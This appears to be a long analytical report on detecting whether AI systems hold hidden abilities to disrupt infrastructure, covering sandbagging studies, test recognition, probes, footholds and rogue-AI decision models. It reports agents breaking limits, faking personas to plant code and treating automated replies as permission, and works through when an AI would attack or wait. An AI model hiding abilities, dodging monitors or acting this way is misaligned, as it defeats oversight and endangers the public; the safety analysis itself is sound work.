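Differences in security between sites make it harder for an intruder to stay hidden if it needs a particular set of 50 targets. It has to avoid the best security team among them, and carelessness at the other 49 doesn't help it much. Volt Typhoon had more choice of targets, and some of its victims were small organisations with limited security that provided important services to larger ones.

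### One flaw in everyone's software

Scale and secrecy mostly stop conflicting when the targets share a component. An attacker who knows of one flaw in a program that runs on ten million computers has one secret to keep, so *n* is 1 even though the flaw affects all of them. Heartbleed was such a flaw in OpenSSL, which millions of websites used to protect their communications. Ablon and Bogart note that many people suspect someone exploited it while it was still a zero-day.

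A flaw in a widely shared program may be more likely to be discovered because more people examine the program. But if an AI had fifty independent footholds, each with a 2% chance of discovery within a year, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was discovered in that time. A single shared flaw would be easier to keep secret than those footholds unless its own chance of discovery within a year was above 64%.

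The XZ Utils backdoor may well have been above 64%, since it lasted only five weeks. A planted backdoor is probably easier to find than an accidental flaw, though, because adding it can cause odd effects such as slow logins. An accidental flaw was there all along and changes nothing until somebody uses it.

A supplier that many organisations trust is in a similar position. If an AI system helped write updates for a security product like CrowdStrike's, it would not need to enter each customer's network, because customers would install the updates themselves. Its access would be openly granted, and very few people might be able to notice its full reach.

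A secret ability to crash digital services worldwide is more plausible than a secret ability to cause a worldwide blackout. Office computers, cloud services and telephone systems share a lot of software, so the ability to disrupt them globally could stay secret. Power stations differ much more from each other, so an attacker would need separate access to more systems and would run more risk of discovery.

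### When AI repairs the flaws

Ablon and Bogart's data end in March 2016, long before AI models could find thousands of flaws. They suggested that outsiders found so few of the group's flaws partly because people who look for exploits to keep use different techniques from people who look for flaws to publish. That protection may be disappearing, because defenders who run an AI model similar to the one that holds the secrets are likely to find many of the same flaws.

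According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a vulnerability in server software, present in several release lines including the latest, and another in a common browser's engine. An attacker would want to hold flaws that survive from one version to the next, but defenders can now find some of them with a commercially available model.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the yearly risk is constant and the average flaw lasts 6.9 years, about 86% of held flaws survive any given year. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the average life falls to a little over eight months, and only about 23% survive a year. A list of 200 flaws would then shrink to about 47. (Nobody has measured the speed-up, and ten is just a round number.)

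The holder would have to keep searching to replace what it lost. Before AI sped up discovery, RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. AI has probably made the work much cheaper, but the constant searching would still make the ability harder to keep secret, because every new search uses computing time that somebody pays for and might ask about.

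However, finding a flaw doesn't repair it. In *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) quotes a finding by the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries that attackers have the most success with a flaw within two years of its disclosure. Many organisations are slow to install patches, so a flaw can remain dangerous after it stops being secret.

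Industrial equipment changes especially slowly. RAND found that minor software updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. A phone flaw therefore has many more chances to be removed by accident, when a programmer rewrites the code around it for some other reason. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product that nobody maintains any more. Repair by AI will therefore help most with software that companies update often, which is also the software where one flaw can affect the most computers.

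None of this helps if the model that looks for flaws leaves some out of its reports. Defenders could use a model from another developer to check its work. The second model might fail to find the same flaws, but it would have no reason to withhold the same ones unless the two models were coordinating or had both learned to withhold such flaws.

### What people noticed in 2026

Three cases from 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice when AI agents exceed their limits. The most detailed account comes from AISI, which ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

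In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The attempt resembles the XZ Utils affair, except that Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust and the agent spent at most a few days. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded.

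The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI took up to three days to notice them. On the morning of the 28th, its security team saw unusual data leaving a test computer and stopped every run within about an hour. General security monitoring caught the agents, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

Three days is short compared with Volt Typhoon's five years, but the agents were trying to finish a task, not keep a secret for years, and they contacted strangers to do it. A system that did nothing after getting access would give a security team much less to notice. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

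According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in late September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had accessed public and non-public files. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that OpenAI itself disclosed cases involving Australian and US government websites.

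OpenAI or the portal's operators may have learned of the break-in long before Albanese publicly confirmed it, so the date of his confirmation doesn't show how quickly anyone detected the agent. The case shows that an agent can get into a government system without authorisation. But it is weak evidence of an ability to disrupt health services, because the system was a statistics portal, which doesn't pay for medical treatment.

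The third case happened entirely in simulation. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, and published the results on 28 September. The model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never completed one, although AISI ran a smaller set of tests on it. When AISI clarified the limits in the instructions, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

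GPT-6 Astra was not especially secretive towards the testers. It often asked for permission before attacking, and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. AISI could read all of this, so the behaviour was fairly easy to notice once somebody had set up the right test.

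AISI used information from earlier incidents to help design that test, and it cautioned that a full assessment would also have to catch failures that no previous model has shown. Tests can miss skills for the same reason, because people mostly test for things they have already thought of. The model may also have recognised that it was in a simulation and changed its behaviour.

Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, thinks people have been too quick to lump the summer's incidents together. He explains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In his view, nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these incidents. This is moderately good news for detecting a secret ability, since developers and testers know how to improve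 monitoring. AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen.

But all of these are cases that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many went unnoticed. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim announced the attack. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

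## How an unused ability could be assessed

Asking an AI system to try to disable the world's infrastructure would be too dangerous a test, because even a failed attempt might black out a city. Assessors therefore have to infer whether the system could do it from smaller parts of the act that they can test safely, and from what they can learn about the system's access.

Insurers have a similar problem with terrorism. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a form from a US government programme that asks insurance companies to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. In the scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the form gives the wind speed. These details let a company work out which of its customers would be in the contaminated area and what it would owe them.

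Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for AI. One group would write detailed accounts of catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each one was and what it would cost. Repeating this would gradually reduce the number of possible disasters that nobody has imagined. It could also make people less worried, because a step that wouldn't work is easier to spot once somebody has written it down. But underwriters have no past worldwide blackouts to check their estimates against, so their probability for one would be partly a guess.

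The most useful result of such an exercise may be the list of steps in each scenario, since testers can try many of the steps separately.

### Testing one step at a time

If every possible route to a global outage includes a step that an AI system can't do, the system lacks the ability to cause one. Passing a separate test of each step is less informative, because the system may still fail to complete them all in a row.

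If an AI fails at one step of an attack, that rules out only the routes that need that step. This makes it hard to test for the ability to carry out a $100 billion attack on the US grid, which GovAI found has no narrow technical bottleneck to check. The main obstacle is coordinating attacks on many targets, and that ability is much harder to test than the ability to find a flaw in one program.

Cyber ranges could test more of this ability than they do now. Testers could add a human security team and see whether a model stays hidden from it for a month. They could also connect fifty small ranges with different equipment and ask the model to act on all of them at once, while engineers try to restore the simulated power. These tests would harm nobody, but they would take a lot of work to build. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, which is one network without a security team.

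Even ranges like these would be simpler than real networks. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, says good tests are hard to develop partly because benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) fail to capture the complexities of the real world.

Well-known public benchmarks are even further from the skills that matter here. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six of them by the capabilities and tendencies that European Union rules ask developers to assess. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. But the six benchmarks mostly tested general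 knowledge and reasoning, and the study left out coding benchmarks. It also did not assess how well developers or AISI test for these skills in private. Still, a model's scores on the well-known benchmarks are almost no help in deciding whether it could escape control.

### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. Without it, a model may score low only because the testers asked badly. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated.

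Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, testers are supposed to use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloads it could do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

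Giving a model more computing helps testers tell whether it failed only because it ran out of time. If its results stop improving, they can be more confident that they have found the limit of what it can do with those tools. If its results are still improving when the computing budget runs out, as Mythos Preview's were on The Last Ones, they have found only a minimum for its ability. It is harder to account for better tools, because someone may invent one soon after the test.

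Fine-tuning can recover a hidden skill, but with enough new material it can also teach the model a skill it didn't have, and then the test no longer measures what the original model could do. Testers can limit this problem by training on very few examples.

### When a model holds back

Models can underperform on purpose, and to a tester this sandbagging can look just like a lack of skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied the problem in 2024 by building models with hidden skills. They trained each model to perform well when its prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password. Because they could measure the model's full ability by entering the password, they knew how much skill there was to recover.

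On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, even those locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, rewarding those answers still often worked.

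These results are reassuring about skills that people can demonstrate. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of any human demonstrator, which is the case that matters most here. Testers could still reward a model for succeeding on a cyber range, since software can check whether the simulated power went off even if no one knows how to turn it off. But this method can fail if the model consistently withholds its skill, because testers then have no successes to reward.

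Greenblatt and colleagues also knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which researchers at AISI and two other organisations removed that advantage. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform in some tests unless they received a password. A second team had to find out which models were sandbagging. To confuse the second team, the first gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

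In the first phase, the investigators had 160 working hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly. They failed to detect that Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, was sandbagging, and were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

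| Model | What it was | Confidence that it was sandbagging, phase one | Confidence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tests only | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Training let the investigators catch Cedar and clear Maple, but they dropped their correct suspicion of Oak and ended with two right out of five. They would have done better by declaring all five models harmless. With so few models, this is weak evidence about how often investigators fail generally, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

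Oak is the most relevant of the five because it underperformed only on hacking tasks. The investigators ran out of time before they could train it on an example of those tasks. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed the underperformance.

Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, which may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a model can do. The example had to come from the same kind of test, because training on tasks where the model wasn't sandbagging didn't reveal the abilities it was hiding on others. Testers therefore have to suspect the right skill before they can recover it.

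Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. Both of their sandbagging models started from the same older model, and most of the tests had clear right answers. A long attack on a defended network can plausibly fail in many ways, so deliberate failure would be harder to recognise.

Statistical checks can also catch a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. Item response theory, which exam boards use, estimates how hard each question is and how able each candidate is from their right and wrong answers. A candidate who solves the hardest problems and misses the easiest ones has an unlikely pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, in experiments where researchers prompted models to sandbag, checking for such patterns caught 90% or more of the runs in which a model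 underperformed selectively, but only 35% of those in which it underperformed evenly. Comparing a model's results with its earlier record caught most of the rest, and together the two checks detected 94% to 97% of sandbagging runs.

The pattern check also wrongly flagged 10% of honest runs. If the combined check had the same error rate and caught 95% of sandbagging, then in 10,000 runs, 100 of which involved sandbagging, it would flag 95 of those and 990 honest runs. Only about one in eleven flagged runs would be sandbagging. The comparison with earlier results also assumes that the model was once honest, but a model that had withheld its hacking skill in every test since training would have no honest results to compare against.

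### Models that recognise tests

A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest in that family.

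These scores are high enough to matter, though Li and colleagues asked the question directly and didn't study whether models would consider it unprompted. Some models do bring it up themselves. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. A model can also recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they studied.

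Recognising a test does not harm a measurement of a model's skill unless the model also has a reason to do badly. Experiments have given different results on how much recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

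Tests of propensity have a worse problem, because a model that knows it is being watched may behave well for that reason alone. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they would break into nearby systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The most likely reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to respect limits, but a model that recognised the test might also never try. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news story, reports that OpenAI still worries about models recognising tests and tries to make its tests resemble real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that at least one outside evaluator has refused to give an opinion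 on a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated.

### Looking inside the model

Because a model's answers can mislead, testers would like to detect abilities it is withholding by looking inside it. They usually use a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a condition, such as deception, from the pattern of numbers inside the model as it runs.

In AISI's contest, probes were better evidence than the models' answers. In many tests, they correctly flagged one sandbagging model as deceptive. But the double negatives also triggered them, and the investigators didn't trust the results enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later research in which probes worked differently from model to model and were poor at detecting unfamiliar kinds of deception.

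Testers can also change a model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. If this also works on models that researchers haven't trained to behave differently in tests, it would address the problem of test recognition fairly directly. It requires access to the model's internals, which a developer always has but an outside tester may not.

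A probe that detects deception gives testers a reason to investigate further, but a negative result rules out very little, because the probe's developers may have trained it on the wrong examples. No existing probe can list everything a model can do, so testers still need to know which abilities they are looking for.

### What a negative test is worth

A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill if the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. As an invented example, suppose testers initially see a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hacking skill. Their test detects the skill 90% of the time if the model tries and 10% of the time if it sandbags, and a model without the skill never passes. If the model fails, the chance that it has the skill drops to about 2% if testers are sure a skilled model would try, but only to about 18% if they are sure it would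 sandbag.

Let *w* be the chance that the model withholds the skill if it has it. The chance that a skilled model fails the test is then:

*m* = (1 − *w*) × 0.1 + *w* × 0.9

After a negative result, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the model has the skill anyway:

P(skill | negative) = 0.2 × *m* ÷ (0.2 × *m* + 0.8)

If the chance of withholding is 10%, *m* is 0.18 and the answer is about 4%. If the chance is 50%, *m* is 0.5 and the answer is about 11%. The last column of the table assumes that the testers also fine-tune the model and that doing so detects a withheld skill 80% of the time.

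| Chance that a skilled model withholds | Chance of skill after a negative test | After a negative test with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 18.4% | 4.8% |

If a model would certainly hide the ability, an ordinary test that finds nothing is nearly worthless, because it lowers the estimated chance that the model has the ability only from 20% to 18.4%. Fine-tuning makes a big difference. Testers who think there is a 50% chance that the model would hide the ability, but who can usually overcome this with fine-tuning, end up with a lower estimate than testers who think the chance is only 10% but can't overcome it.

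Repeating the same test helps much less when a model may be withholding a skill. If a model with the skill has a 50% chance of withholding it on every test, five negative results still leave about a 7% chance that the model has it. If withholding were impossible, they would leave almost no chance. Testers should therefore spend money on a different kind of test, or on better elicitation, before repeating the same one.

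Testers can also use this calculation to judge whether a model that failed the test, but turns out to have had the skill, held back. If the chance of withholding was 10%, the model is as likely to have held back as to have tried and been unlucky. If the chance was 50%, it is nine times as likely to have held back.

Nobody knows the right value of *w* for any current model. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research area. If its testers find it, they can either use elicitation that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's skill. The second option is safer when elicitation is doubtful, but its drawback is that it may require treating every model that might be sandbagging as dangerous.

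All of these percentages concern skill. If there is an 11% chance that a model has the skill, and a 10% chance that a model with the skill also has the necessary means, there is only about a 1% chance that it has the ability. An assessor who can't make a model reveal its skill may learn more by examining its access.

### Access and footholds

An inventory of a system's access and resources would list every network it can reach, every password it holds, the machines it can control, its budget and how many copies can run. It would also record which limits are technical barriers and which are only instructions. If a complete inventory shows that a model can reach only a word processor, the model can't cause a blackout today, however skilled it is. Sandbagging can't distort the inventory because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

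Getting a complete list would be difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, distinguishes the companies that develop models, those that run them, those that offer them to customers, and the people who use them. Each group has only part of the information, like the water companies in the earlier example. Somebody would have to combine their lists, and the combined list would be very useful to an attacker.

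An inventory of a model's access also shows only what people meant to allow. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents got past controls that were supposed to isolate them, so a correct list of their permissions would have understated what they could reach. Assessors should ask what else a model could break into from each system on the list. The answer depends on the model's hacking skill, which it may be withholding, so examining access doesn't entirely avoid that problem.

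Searching infrastructure for unexplained footholds could reveal access that nobody granted. Suppose an AI system has footholds in 50 of the 7,000 or so power plants in the continental United States, and searching a plant that has a foothold has a 50% chance of finding it. Searching 100 randomly chosen plants would find at least one foothold only about 30% of the time. Searchers would need to search about 840 plants to have a 95% chance. They could do better by starting with the plants that matter most to the grid, since an attacker would probably want access to those.

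A search that finds nothing rules out a large number of easily detected footholds, but a few well-hidden ones could remain. It also can't rule out that the AI knows of a flaw it could use to gain access, since defenders would have to find the flaw itself.

Even a search that finds an intrusion may not reveal who the intruder is. Developers could help by recording everything their AI agents do on networks, so that investigators could compare the times and methods with those of the intrusion.

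### What official thresholds measure

Developers use tests like these to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The best-known threshold for hacking is OpenAI's "Critical" level. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them at every level of severity, or if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

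The level below, "High", covers models that remove existing obstacles to large hacking operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. GPT-5.6 Sol was at this level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September it had decided that the model met the threshold, the first to do so, and two days later it released the model. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

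The evidence for GPT-6 Astra's rating came from automated tests and human experts. In one test on recently published browser flaws, the model found and exploited two more that were previously unknown. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. These results are serious because browsers and operating systems run on a great many computers, but they fall short of demonstrating success against "many" critical systems of different kinds. OpenAI published much less about other kinds of critical system.

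OpenAI explains the rating as what GPT-6 Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so it measures skill. The model would keep the rating even on a computer without a network connection, where it couldn't disable anything. The definition also doesn't require a model to stay hidden, hold access to many sites, or stop engineers from restoring a service. A Critical model might therefore be unable to cause a long blackout even if it were given all the tools and access it requested.

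OpenAI considers a model's means of acting later in its process, when it chooses safeguards. It accepts restricted permissions and a lack of ways to act on the world, among other things, as reasons to believe that a misaligned model can't do serious harm. This order is sensible because a developer can measure a model's skill before it knows who the customers will be. The weakness is that the means can change after the assessment. OpenAI's rules call for a new assessment after some significant changes in how it offers a model, but people might not recognize a significant change if a thousand customers each connected the model to one more machine.

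Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached the Critical thresholds, so these definitions may change.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, set formal thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. It had no formal threshold for hacking, but listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate.

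The European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their legal duties, comes closer to assessing ability. Prandi and colleagues describe it as dividing the subject into capabilities, propensities and affordances, much as Apollo Research does. The Code's list of capabilities includes attacking computer systems, evading human oversight and controlling physical equipment. A developer who followed this scheme carefully would have to ask what a model could do in its actual surroundings. But the list doesn't set a level of hacking skill that counts as too much.

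A threshold can also be based on the damage a model could cause. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. GovAI thinks $10 billion may be a more useful threshold than the $100 billion in its grid scenario.

The argument is that a threshold of $100 billion would seldom change what a developer has reason to do. First, a model that let unskilled people reach that figure would already be worrying for other reasons. Second, if fear of retaliation is what restrains the most capable states, making the attack easier for them would have an unclear effect on the risk.

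GovAI was considering misuse, and its point about states doesn't apply well to an AI system acting alone, which might not fear retaliation. A lower threshold still makes sense because a system would probably become able to cause $10 billion in damage before it could cause $100 billion, giving people some time to respond. The smaller attack would also need fewer targets, so testers could simulate more of it and would have to guess less about the rest.

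## Why an AI might not use an ability it has

An AI that could disable global infrastructure might have no interest in doing so. It might also think it would be wrong, fear the consequences, or be waiting for a better opportunity. Someone who sees only that the AI hasn't acted can't tell which of these reasons applies.

Similar explanations could apply to an AI system that is able to disable infrastructure and doesn't. It matters which one is true, because they stop holding under different conditions. A system with no reason to cause a blackout would need a new goal before it became dangerous, while one that is afraid of failing would only need better odds. (Words like "want" and "afraid" are shorthand here for what a system's choices favour and avoid. They don't imply feelings.)

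### No reason to act

The simplest explanation is that a blackout wouldn't help the system do anything it is trying to do. A model that writes reports for an electricity company gains nothing when the company loses power. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying to learn how their test's scorer worked, and shutting down Hugging Face wouldn't have helped them do that.

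Many researchers doubt that this will protect us from more capable systems, because power is useful for a very wide range of goals, an idea they call instrumental convergence. A system with the goal of making money or curing a disease could pursue it more effectively with more computers and fewer people able to interfere.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, thinks people often leave the idea too vague. He sets out what else has to be true before an AI "goes rogue", by which he means seeking power in harmful ways nobody intended. The AI has to make plans, act on them, and stick to one long enough to finish it. It has to consider a rogue plan. It also has to care about results in the world over a period long enough for power to be useful. If an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task, extra computers might help, but it may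 not have time to break into them.

Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that meet most of these conditions, because they want agents that can run a business or manage someone's pension. He is less sure how far into the future such agents will care about results, and sees no strong commercial case for building one whose concern has no time limit.

Disabling infrastructure is also harder to explain than seizing it, because an AI could use a telephone network it had taken over but not one it had switched off. It would usually need some further reason to disable infrastructure. Steinhardt's imaginary physics system, for example, disrupted power grids to stop people from shutting it down.

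### Values that rule it out

An AI's training might also make it unwilling to do something that would serve its goals, which Carlsmith calls inhibition. An earlier version of his argument, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, compares this to wanting the money in a bank but being unwilling to steal it. Some inhibitions are like a phobia that a person considers irrational and would happily lose, while others are like principles the person would want to keep. An AI that can influence its own training might get rid of an inhibition it didn't endorse.

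An inhibition can fail because something else outweighs it or because the AI finds a way round it. Researchers call the second failure the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. For example, a model trained never to attack a power grid might not count a badly timed maintenance shutdown as an attack. The more ways there are to cause an outage, the more likely the training missed one.

An AI with very strong inhibitions can't do much work, so strengthening them isn't always a good solution. For example, a model that helps run a power grid sometimes has to switch parts of it off.

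### When acting beats not acting

Carlsmith simplifies the decision to a comparison between the AI's best rogue option and its best non-rogue option. In numbers, the AI goes rogue if:

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

- *p* is the AI's own estimate of the chance that its best rogue option would succeed.
- *S* is the value it places on success, after subtracting how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
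- *F* is the value it places on trying and failing.
- *B* is the value of its best option that doesn't involve going rogue.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of stealing $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Liking her job raises *B*, hating dishonesty lowers *S*, and fearing prison lowers *F*.

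Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, an AI values a successful attack (*S*) at 100, a failed attack (*F*) at −100 and not attacking (*B*) at 40. If its chance of success is *p*, attacking is worth 200*p* − 100, which is more than 40 only if *p* is above 0.7. An AI that gives itself a 50% chance would value the attempt at zero and carry on with its ordinary work, even if it had no moral objection to the attack.

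An AI with a 60% chance of success has the ability, since it would probably succeed, but with these numbers it has no reason to try. The AI might also overestimate its chance and attack and fail, or underestimate it and never find out that it could have succeeded.

An AI also depends on some of the infrastructure it might disable, such as the electricity supply to its data centre. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly argues that someone who would like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom may not want to take it if that means destroying it with nuclear weapons. If the damage to the AI's own supplies reduced *S* to 20, even certain success would be worth less than the 40 it gets from behaving well, so it would never act.

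The table shows how sensitive the decision is to these values.

| Situation | *S* | *F* | *B* | Acts if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | −100 | 40 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary work is worth more to the AI | 100 | −100 | 80 | 0.9 |
| Failure costs nothing | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0.4 |
| The outage also harms the AI | 20 | −100 | 40 | Never |
| The outage harms the AI, but people are about to delete it | 20 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

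The last row shows why an AI's need for electricity is only a limited safeguard. An AI that expects people to delete it may have nothing to lose, so even a tiny chance of success is enough reason to attack. Dependence also does little to prevent an attack that spares the AI's own supplies, such as one that blacks out a distant country or crashes only telephone networks.

According to Carlsmith, much of the classic case for expecting AI to go rogue assumes a system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Its chance of success is close to 1, so it can ignore *F*, and it can choose a method that none of its inhibitions rule out. Its choice then depends only on whether *S* is greater than *B*. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that very fast progress could produce such a system, but not obvious, because people could use the other powerful AI systems that would exist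 by then to restrain it.

Attacking dozens or hundreds of well-run sites at once looks much harder. An AI considering such an attack would have to take the risk of failure seriously, which would give it a reason to delay.

### The treacherous turn

Suppose the AI with a 50% chance of success expects to have an 80% chance later. Attacking now is worth 0 to it, never attacking is worth 40, and attacking at 80% would be worth 60, so it should do its ordinary work and wait.

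The best-known account of an AI that waits is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines that, over the years, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it in a closed environment. It behaves well, and increasingly so as they improve it, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it turns on them without warning, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

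The people in the story make the natural mistake of assuming that a more intelligent AI is safer. Greater intelligence corrects the poor judgement that caused the early accidents, but it also makes an AI with harmful goals better at achieving them.

*Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, gives a reason an AI might cooperate at first without deceiving anyone. A weak agent may get more of what it wants through cooperation and trade than by force. It loses that reason to cooperate once it is strong enough to take what it wants.

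Bostrom warned against interpreting the idea too narrowly. In one variant, an AI's goal is to please its project's sponsor, and for a long time the only way it knows to do this is to be helpful and earn money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, it isn't hiding anything. An AI could similarly have the ability to disable infrastructure years before it worked out that doing so would serve one of its goals.

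In another variant, an AI doesn't mind being shut down because it expects people to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction in some reassuring way so that the engineers trust the next system more. Such an AI wouldn't attack out of fear of deletion, but its need for electricity would also do little to deter it.

Waiting has its own risks. Suppose that the AI is keeping secret footholds in other people's networks, and that discovery would be as bad for it as a failed attack. If the chance of discovery during the wait is *q*, the plan is worth:

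60(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 60 − 160*q*

This is better than giving up the plan, which is worth 40, only if *q* is below 12.5%. In the earlier example of 50 independent footholds, *q* was 64% over a year, so an AI that had to wait a year should abandon that plan. When the footholds were all hard to spot for the same reason, *q* was only 10%, and waiting would be worth 44, slightly more than giving up.

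An AI that only knows of a software flaw is in a much better position, because a repair would remove the opportunity without exposing the AI. It would still have the 40 from its ordinary work, so it loses almost nothing by waiting. Patience is therefore most plausible in an AI that has skill and knowledge but hasn't yet broken into anything.

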